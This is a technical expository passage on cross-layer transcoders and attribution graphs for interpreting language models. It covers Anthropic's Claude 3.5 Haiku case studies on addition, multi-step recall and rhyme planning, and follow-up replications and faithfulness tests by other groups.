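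The researchers measured reconstruction error, L0 and two automated interpretability scores. The sorting test, which the team had already used on autoencoders, asked Claude which of two randomly chosen features was active on further texts. In the contrastive test, Claude first wrote pairs of prompts alike except in one key respect. The researchers then picked out features active on only one prompt of a pair, and Claude used each feature's examples to guess which prompt had activated it.

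CLTs beat PLTs on all of these measures, and both beat the thresholded neurons by a wide margin. Both interpretability scores also improved as the CLTs grew. When the threshold was high enough to make neurons about as interpretable as the features of the smallest dictionaries, the neurons damaged the model's behaviour significantly more than a transcoder or CLT did. This was the team's main argument in 2025 for not going back to neurons, but results from 2026 have made it look weaker.

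The comparison with PLTs matches the two kinds of dictionary by total number of features, but a CLT feature has many more parameters than a PLT feature.

Good interpretability scores are also fairly easy to get. The sorting test pairs features at random, so a rough idea of what each one does is usually enough to tell them apart. Rough ideas can be wrong, as the researchers found with two-digit addition. It has only 10,000 possible problems, so they could chart a feature's activity on every one. They had made numerous mistakes when they labelled the same features only from examples of text. For instance, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it fires when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Few topics can be checked this completely, and the researchers expected the problem to be worse for something like the many subtle variations of refusal.

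Many of the CLT's early-layer features respond to particular words. Later ones include a feature for the danger of mixing household cleaning chemicals, one that makes the model output a number nine greater than another number in the text, and one that promotes the names of US state capitals. Some features write mainly to one or a few layers, and others write strongly all the way to the end of the model. Some are still polysemantic, especially in early layers. One fires on the token "rhythm", on Michael Jordan and on several other unrelated things, much as a polysemantic neuron would.

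### What the extra decoders cost

Each PLT feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, while a CLT feature has one encoder vector and a decoder vector for its own layer and each later one. With 17 layers, the number of decoder vectors per CLT feature falls from 17 in the first layer to one in the last and averages nine, so a CLT feature has ten vectors on average, compared with two for a PLT feature. Without special optimisations, the computation per training token is proportional to the number of parameters, so training a CLT with 10 million features on 18L takes about as much computation as training PLTs with 50 million.

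As a guide for other groups, Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, running at half its peak speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

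On a machine with eight of these chips, the first run would take a little over a day and the second about 20 days. The largest Haiku run used six times as many features and more than five times as many tokens as the second run. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, but if they matched those of the larger Gemma model, the run would have needed over 100,000 H100-hours.

CLTs also require more communication between chips. The features don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of them and computes their share of the predictions, and the chips then add their shares together. Because a CLT feature can affect the output of every later layer, for the same amount of arithmetic on each chip, a CLT multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers in the model.

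Much of the arithmetic is avoidable in principle. Only a hundred or so features out of millions are active on a token, and a program could skip the decoder vectors of the rest because they add nothing to the output. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented this, but estimated that it could cut the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Draye and colleagues implemented a version that takes over once few enough features are active. They trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They still list the resources needed to train and analyse CLTs among the method's limitations.

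Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs and PLTs trained with equal compute. The CLTs did better on some measures and about the same on others, even without the optimisation for inactive features, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes. This was a better result for shared features than the acausal crosscoder's in October 2024, though on a different task. The CLTs' advantage was much smaller than in the comparison at equal feature counts. At equal compute, the main argument for CLTs over PLTs is that they give simpler circuits.

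### A provisional unit

Ameisen and colleagues wrote near the start of the paper that researchers could replace the CLT with PLTs or even raw MLP neurons, keep the rest of the method, and still get useful insights. They added that better methods than CLTs would probably be developed. In the appendix, they repeated that another group might find PLTs easier to build or more cost-effective, and said they expected graphs made with raw neurons to be informative too.

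Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic's researchers sound more committed. They list the choices they consider robust, including learned features over neurons, transcoders over autoencoders on the residual stream, and cross-layer transcoders over per-layer ones. This is compatible with their more tentative position, because by robust they meant that successful methods would make similar choices "or find other ways of dealing with the underlying issues". They were confident about the problems, such as polysemantic neurons, nonlinear MLP layers and repetition across layers, but much less confident about this particular solution.

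Anthropic's team had reason for caution because feature splitting, which it had first seen in 2023, still occurred in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" would be active on all twelve, but the team found no such feature. In the CLT with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the CLT with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

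Researchers must therefore choose between a smaller CLT, whose features are more general, and a larger one, which captures more of the computation. The team worked around this by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They thought a proper solution would need dictionaries that hold concepts at several levels of generality at once, as the Matryoshka autoencoders mentioned earlier try to do. If they are right, a flat list of features won't solve the problem for autoencoders or CLTs, however large the list gets.

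The CLT was trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparse feature activations, but the team also wanted sparse, interpretable connections between features and a replacement model that works by the same steps as the original. Even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would give different outputs on unfamiliar text. The team hoped to reduce this risk by training on varied data and by making the CLT reproduce every layer's output, which leaves it less freedom than matching only the model's final output would. They did not regard this as a guarantee, and relied on checking the results afterwards.

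The team thought progress might come from gradual improvements to cross-layer transcoders, or that a radically different way of decomposing models might work better at scale. It was soon trying alternatives. Later in 2025, a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread called the transcoder approach very useful, then compared transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a different kind of replacement for MLP layers.

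## March 2025: attribution graphs, how they are built and tested

A cross-layer transcoder breaks a model's MLP layers into features, but a list of features doesn't explain how the model reaches a particular answer. To explain that, Ameisen and colleagues drew attribution graphs. Each graph traces, for one prompt, how the input tokens and active features combine to produce the next token. The replacement model, which uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, agreed with the original on only about half of the test prompts. This made it too inaccurate to base the graphs on, so the researchers built a corrected version for each prompt they wanted to explain.

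### An exact copy for one prompt

The corrected version is the local replacement model. To build it, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer, every attention pattern and every normalisation denominator (the number that the model divides the residual stream by before a layer reads it). They then change the replacement model in two ways:

1. The attention layers use the recorded patterns and normalisation uses the recorded denominators, whatever the stream contains.
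2. At each layer and token position, the model adds a fixed error vector to the CLT's prediction. This vector is the original MLP output minus the prediction.

With the errors added back, every layer receives the same input as in the original model, so all activations and output scores match exactly. This is not evidence that the CLT is good, because even a CLT that predicted zero everywhere would match. The error vectors would then contain every MLP output in full. A better CLT leaves less of the computation to the error vectors, which nobody can interpret.

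The match also holds only for the original prompt. If a researcher changes something inside the model, the error vectors stay fixed, although the CLT's real errors would change. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

Fixing these quantities makes the interactions between features linear. A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear step: the neurons' activation function, the calculation of attention patterns, and normalisation. The local replacement model replaces the neurons with CLT features and holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant. One feature's output then reaches another's input only through addition, multiplication by the attention heads' fixed OV matrices, and division by fixed numbers, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its contribution to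 every later feature. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own JumpReLU, which acts on the sum of the contributions it receives. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs can't explain why attention moved a piece of information, which is the part that matters on some prompts.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- **Embedding nodes** stand for the input tokens.
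- **Feature nodes** stand for features that are active at a particular token position.
- **Error nodes** stand for the error vectors. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.
- **Output nodes** stand for candidate next tokens. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, which presents an open-source library for drawing these graphs, the default is the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

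The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source feature's activation and w(s → t) is a weight that is constant for the prompt. The weight adds up every linear path from the places where the source writes to the place where the target reads. When both features are at the same token position and no attention head is involved, it is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target, multiplied by the target's encoder vector. A path through an attention head also picks up the head's attention weight and its OV matrix. For embedding and error nodes, the vector itself replaces the activation and the decoder.

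The two-layer example from the previous section shows the arithmetic. In that example, a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 wrote (2, 0) to layer 1 and (1, 0) to layer 2, a Denmark feature at layer 2 wrote (0, 1), and each layer had a small error. Suppose the token's embedding is (0.3, 0), a third feature at layer 3 reads along (1, 1), and normalisation divides by 1.

| Source | What it adds to the stream | Edge to the third feature |
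|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| Copenhagen feature | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Denmark feature | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Error at layer 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Error at layer 2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |

The edges add up to 4.5. The stream in the original model is (3.4, 1.1) at this point, and its dot product with (1, 1) is also 4.5. In general, a feature's pre-activation, the number that goes into its JumpReLU, is the sum of its incoming edges. Dunefsky and colleagues had a similar rule for their transcoder circuits, but it held only if the transcoders made no errors. Adding error nodes makes the rule hold for any transcoder.

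To calculate the edges, the researchers run one backward pass through the model for each target node, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. The computation required therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

The edges are contributions on one prompt and don't describe what the model would do on another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which draws graphs between pieces of a model's weight matrices, points out that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone. Anthropic's graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not include the suppressed group. Ameisen and colleagues found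 this group by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### Measuring influence

A node can affect the output through long chains of other nodes, so its direct edge to the output may say little about its importance. The researchers therefore calculate a node's influence over all paths. A small graph with invented numbers is enough to follow the method. It has one embedding node for the token "Dallas", a Dallas feature, a Texas feature, one error node, and an output node for "Austin". The edges are:

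- token to Dallas feature: 4
- Dallas feature to Texas feature: 3
- error to Texas feature: −1
- Dallas feature to "Austin": 1
- Texas feature to "Austin": 3
- error to "Austin": 1

The first step is to drop the minus signs and divide each edge by the total going into its target. This gives the normalised adjacency matrix A, with a row for each target:

| Target | From token | From Dallas | From Texas | From error |
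|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas feature | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Austin" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A contains the one-step paths. Multiplying it by itself gives the two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and A³ gives the three-step paths. The indirect influence matrix adds them all:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In this graph, the series stops after A³, because no path has more than three steps. The row of B for "Austin" is:

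| Source | Calculation | Influence on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dallas feature | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Token | 1 × 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Error | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.35 |

If there are several output nodes, the researchers average their rows, weighting each by its token's probability. Because the method ignores signs, a node that makes the answer less likely can have as much influence as one that makes it more likely.

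Two scores measure how much of the computation the graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through features. Here it is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.65, and the other 35% starts at the error node. The completeness score looks at each node separately, takes the share of its inputs that don't come from errors, and averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence. The output node counts with weight 1:

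(0.65 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.65 + 0.6 + 1) = 0.84

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the model's input. If each node gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, a chain of two links has a replacement score of 64% and a chain of four has 41%, while completeness is 80% for both.

### Pruning and grouping

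Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its entry in A by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. In the small graph, the edge from Texas to "Austin" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the edge from the error to Texas scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

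The researchers chose both cutoffs by hand. Pruning at these levels typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The graph for an invented acronym, where the model has to complete "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG", shows the effect of the node cutoff. The completeness scores count pruned nodes as errors.

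| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They also grow with the length of the text, because each token position has its own nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) estimates that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 128,000 candidate nodes across four layers.

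The researchers do the last step by hand. They read the text that activates each important feature, label the feature, and combine features with similar roles into supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the kinds of group they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a pipeline to automate it, which starts by cutting each graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

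The simple diagrams in Anthropic's papers are therefore several steps away from the original model. The team deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about maths. Readers have to judge from the labelled features whether the groups make sense.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

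Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew the graph for its answer, 95. They labeled the features active on the equals sign using their charts of all 10,000 two-digit sums.

Anthropic found three main types of feature involved in addition. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers being added, such as any number ending in 9. "Lookup table" features respond to a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. "Sum" features respond to a property of the answer, such as ending in 5.

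These features form parallel pathways. One works out roughly how large the answer is, and another works out its last digit:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Add | a number near 57 | a number ending in 9 |
| Lookup table | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Sum | the answer is near 92 | the answer ends in 5 |

A third pathway has intermediate precision. The pathways combine in features for answers ending in 95 and in the output. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the approximate sum and the last digit are enough to determine the exact answer.

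The lookup stage is necessary because no single feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose one feature fired whenever two numbers added up to 5. Its pre-activation is a constant plus one amount for the first number and another for the second, so its pre-activations on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those on 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. The same argument applies to neurons, so the model also needs an intermediate step.

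To test the graph, the researchers intervened in the original model. For each supernode, they set the features to the negative of their normal activations and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

- Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" weakened everything in the last-digit pathway and left most of the rough-size pathway intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9.
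- Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, from the last digit of 6 + 6.
- Suppressing the rough-size features for either number weakened that pathway and left the last-digit pathway alone.
- Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

The separation into pathways is the well-supported part of this account. The answer 98 fits it well, but the answer 91 shows that the graph doesn't predict exactly what the damaged model will output, and Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading much into the particular numbers.

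Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions was also guaranteed. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researchers had to choose a range of layers to change. They fixed the MLP outputs within that range in advance and froze the attention patterns throughout, so a suppressed feature's direct effect on another feature in the range follows from the same arithmetic as the graph's edges. The informative results are the effects further downstream and, above all, the change in the model's answer. For each test, the researchers generally used the range with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

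*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku published the same day, reports that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires outside explicit arithmetic, in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

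They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same parallel pathways as before, so the model's description did not match its computation.

Nikankin and colleagues had already analyzed neurons and proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", including some for size and remainders. The CLT features confirm much of this and also show the lookup stage and the connections between heuristics. Addition therefore demonstrates attribution graphs well, but it is weaker evidence that researchers needed a new unit of analysis to see what the model was doing.

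### From one prompt to every prompt

Because a graph for 36+59 doesn't establish how the model adds other numbers, Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights, the part of each edge that is the same for all texts. Most of the virtual weights between features active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition prompts made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

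Outside such a narrow area, interference weights made the connections hard to interpret. In the 18-layer research model (18L), many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming a game led to features with no clear connection to games. Even among extremely large positive weights, a significant share linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. When the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together, many more of the top connections became interpretable. But this correction misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is almost never active at the same time as it. The correction therefore shrinks a connection that may matter a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues write that circuit research would ideally find interpretable units with connections that hold everywhere,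 and they concede that a graph valid for one prompt falls short of this.

### Dallas, and a rhyme chosen in advance

The companion paper applied the graphs to nine kinds of behaviour, using the 30-million-feature CLT. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

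The interventions supported the two-step account. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression tests because suppression can cause wrong answers in many ways, whereas the swap would produce the new state's capital only if the model used the state as an intermediate step.

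The second well-known case concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ends the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of the line. Steering these features changed the last word only at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the words in the middle of the line so that they led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated a feature for a new word, "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

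*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports planned words in only about half of the poems studied, either because the CLT lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. Later work suggests that the second explanation holds for at least some other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders to study Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the second, so these features affect a word several tokens ahead. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models do little of the backward planning seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although their planning ability seemed to increase with size.

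Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own judgement of what was satisfying. The published cases are all from that quarter, and the researchers stressed that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases are therefore evidence of what the method can find, but a researcher with a new prompt should expect it to fail more often than not. The method clearly failed on an obfuscated request for malware, which the model refused. Almost all of the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

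### Cross-layer against per-layer graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs from different dictionaries on 18L, using 260 short texts. They found that the largest improvement in the scores came from replacing per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with a CLT, and that adding features brought large but diminishing gains. They illustrate the differences with individual prompts:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT, 10 million features | PLTs, 10 million features |
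|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen: | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The average path length is the average number of edges on the paths from an input token to the output, with stronger paths counting for more. In the small graph above, it is about 2.7.

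The two completeness scores are nearly equal, so the PLT features explain almost as much of each node's input as the CLT features do. The replacement scores are far apart, at 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLT, and a rough calculation suggests that path length accounts for most of the gap. If each link keeps 80% of the influence, a CLT path of 2.3 links keeps about 60%. If each link keeps 78%, a PLT path of 3.7 links keeps about 40%. The path lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a CLT could score far better without describing any single step much more accurately.

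Both dictionaries have 10 million features, so the PLTs took much less computation to train. Larger PLTs would probably have narrowed the gap in scores, but their features would still write only to their own layer, which is the main cause of the long paths.

The prompt about Zagreb, an analogy the model has to complete with "Denmark", shows the benefits and drawbacks of a CLT's shorter paths. The PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each of which activates the next. The CLT collapses these into features at layer 1 that write directly to later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, and a missing Copenhagen feature in one dictionary in the middle of the chain is less likely to stop researchers from tracing the path.

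But the PLT graph also contains an interaction that is missing from the CLT graph. Some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features at layer 1 account for the later Copenhagen signal on their own, so Denmark has no part in maintaining it. If the original model uses this loop, suppressing Denmark in a middle layer should weaken Copenhagen in later layers, as the PLT graph predicts. The CLT graph predicts no change.

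Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here to the extent that the original model uses the loop. Neither the replacement score nor the path length would reveal the problem. A dictionary can improve both by leaving out steps that the model takes, which is a serious weakness in using them to choose a unit of analysis.

### Comparing the graphs with the original model

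To check whether the graphs describe the original model, the researchers had to intervene on its internal activity. They first tested the influence scores by removing each active feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence on the output predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation. The multi-step paths in the graphs therefore contain information about which features matter.

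The researchers then tested the connections between features, again on 20 prompts. They removed one feature at a time, measured the change in the activations of later features, and compared it with the influence given by the graph. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order. Few pairs of features had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. However, the researchers removed each feature over only three layers, and some of the direct effects agree automatically, so the figure probably overstates somewhat how well the graphs match the model.

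Der and colleagues later ran a similar test on graphs in which each node is an autoencoder feature averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. They compared the strongest edges with the effects of 36,000 interventions on an open Qwen model. Nearly all the edges had the right sign, but their sizes correlated less with the measured effects as the conversations got longer. The researchers attribute this to indirect effects that a linear estimate leaves out and that build up over longer texts.

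A more demanding test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same small change to both, for example by altering a feature at layer 5, and tracked the effects through later layers. One layer on, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where predicting no change would give 1. Agreement then got significantly worse with each layer. The direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but its size could be very wrong after several layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause, because normalisation in the original model adjusts when the stream grows.

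These results are compatible with the successful interventions, because in the case studies the researchers changed whole groups of features by large amounts and checked only whether later groups and the answer moved in the expected direction. The graphs can be right about that direction and still be wrong about the size of an effect ten layers later. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level, with good predictions a few layers after a change and much worse ones many layers after.

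PLTs predicted the direction of the changes about as well as CLTs did. They had a smaller squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLTs the errors built up slightly faster over the following layers, possibly because paths through PLTs are longer. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better and had more interpretable features than smaller ones, but were if anything slightly less faithful.

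## April 2025 to mid-2026: replications, repairs and doubts about faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues tested their circuits on Anthropic's own models, using training code that the company did not release, so other researchers could not repeat the experiments from the published description. Over the next year, several groups rebuilt the method for small open models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's team worked on two weaknesses in the method. Attribution graphs did not explain why attention moved information from one token to another, and a transcoder could produce the right outputs through different steps than the model used.

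### A public version of the method

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library, which draws attribution graphs for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the company's Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, so people can make and label a graph without running code. Users who run the code can also change a feature's value and see how the model's output changes.

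The first version supported only per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which Google DeepMind had already trained for its Gemma 2 models. Support for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) came later in 2025, by which time people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

### What other groups reproduced

EleutherAI, an open research group, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote their own versions of the method. Researchers from both then joined colleagues at Anthropic, Decode and Google DeepMind to compare results. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dallas example replicated in Gemma 2 2B, a fairly weak model. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin". It also had a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin".

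Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence. The model uses them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Altering these features changed how the model continued the text.

Goodfire ran a stricter test, on a task where researchers already knew much of the mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the start-year prompts that Dunefsky and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small, such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced the answers to particular neurons in 2023. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. It had 79 active features per token and reached 59% token accuracy, close to the 50% match that Anthropic had reported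 for its 18-layer research model.

The team drew the graph for 1711, took the most influential features, and ran about 100 prompts with other start years to see which answers each feature promoted.

| Feature | Start years that activate it | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest input to the answer "18" | No clear pattern | Mainly above 60 |
| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Around 11 |
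| Wrong direction | Below 27 | Low numbers, including those below the start year |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |

The neurons from 2023 followed the rule more cleanly, suppressing years below the start year and promoting those above it, whereas several CLT features look more like special cases. The parity feature also fires on "and" in "pros and cons" and "or" in "right or wrong", so it may represent opposites in general and have little to do with dates. Goodfire concluded that a CLT can find relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but with somewhat less tidy results. Choosing features from a single prompt may explain part of the difference.

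The training objective may explain the rest, because it rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not the geometry of that information. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup features for particular pairs of digits but not the helix. According to the joint report, transcoders can "shatter" such structures. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

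### Did the cross-layer part hold up?

The groups in the joint project compared designs by training several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and measuring their replacement scores on 260 prompts. CLTs generally beat PLTs, on Llama 3.2 1B as well, but the researchers added that PLTs were not dramatically worse.

They also looked for ways to get the same benefit with less compute. One candidate was the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the MLP layer's input to its output. EleutherAI introduced it in January 2025, and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that it achieved a better tradeoff than an SAE between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions. In the joint tests on GPT-2, skip PLTs had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but generally no better replacement scores. The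 researchers suspect that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, skip PLTs had a net advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

Another candidate, the incremental CLT, saves memory by having all features that write to a layer share that layer's decoders. It did about as well as a PLT with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection, it matched a full CLT, but the researchers had not yet explained why.

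Training one skip PLT to match the model's final predictions, as well as each layer's output, reduced the divergence between the original and replacement models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graph's replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

The joint report disagrees with Ameisen and colleagues about whether the training data needs to be shuffled token by token. The other groups found that training without shuffling was less stable but that final performance hardly changed. This matters to smaller groups because storing activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes.

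CLT-Forge, a training library released in March 2026, reduces that burden by compressing the stored activations. For a run of 300 million tokens on Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues cut the storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Across GPT-2 and Llama, their CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These results match other groups' results on small models, but they don't show that such CLTs would do as well on a model the size of Claude.

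In one vision model, the cross-layer design made little difference to how well a transcoder imitates the model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer that classifies images by comparing them with text labels. They replaced all 12 MLP layers at once with each type of transcoder and measured how often the model still chose the right label.

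| Image dataset | Original model | With PLTs | With CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

These losses came from the image-patch tokens. When the researchers replaced the MLP outputs only for the classification token, which summarises the whole image, both kinds stayed within half a percentage point of the original, with CLTs very slightly ahead. Judging by the CLT's weights, this may be because each layer's output on patch tokens came mostly from that layer's features, so the cross-layer decoders contributed little, while many layers contributed on the classification token. Chatzoudis and colleagues used CLTs for the rest of their study because CLTs make those contributions visible, not for their accuracy.

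Other researchers have applied CLTs to specific questions. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses them to study how models handle several languages, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) combines CLT-Forge with CLTs from the circuit-tracer library. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applies CLTs to models of protein sequences.

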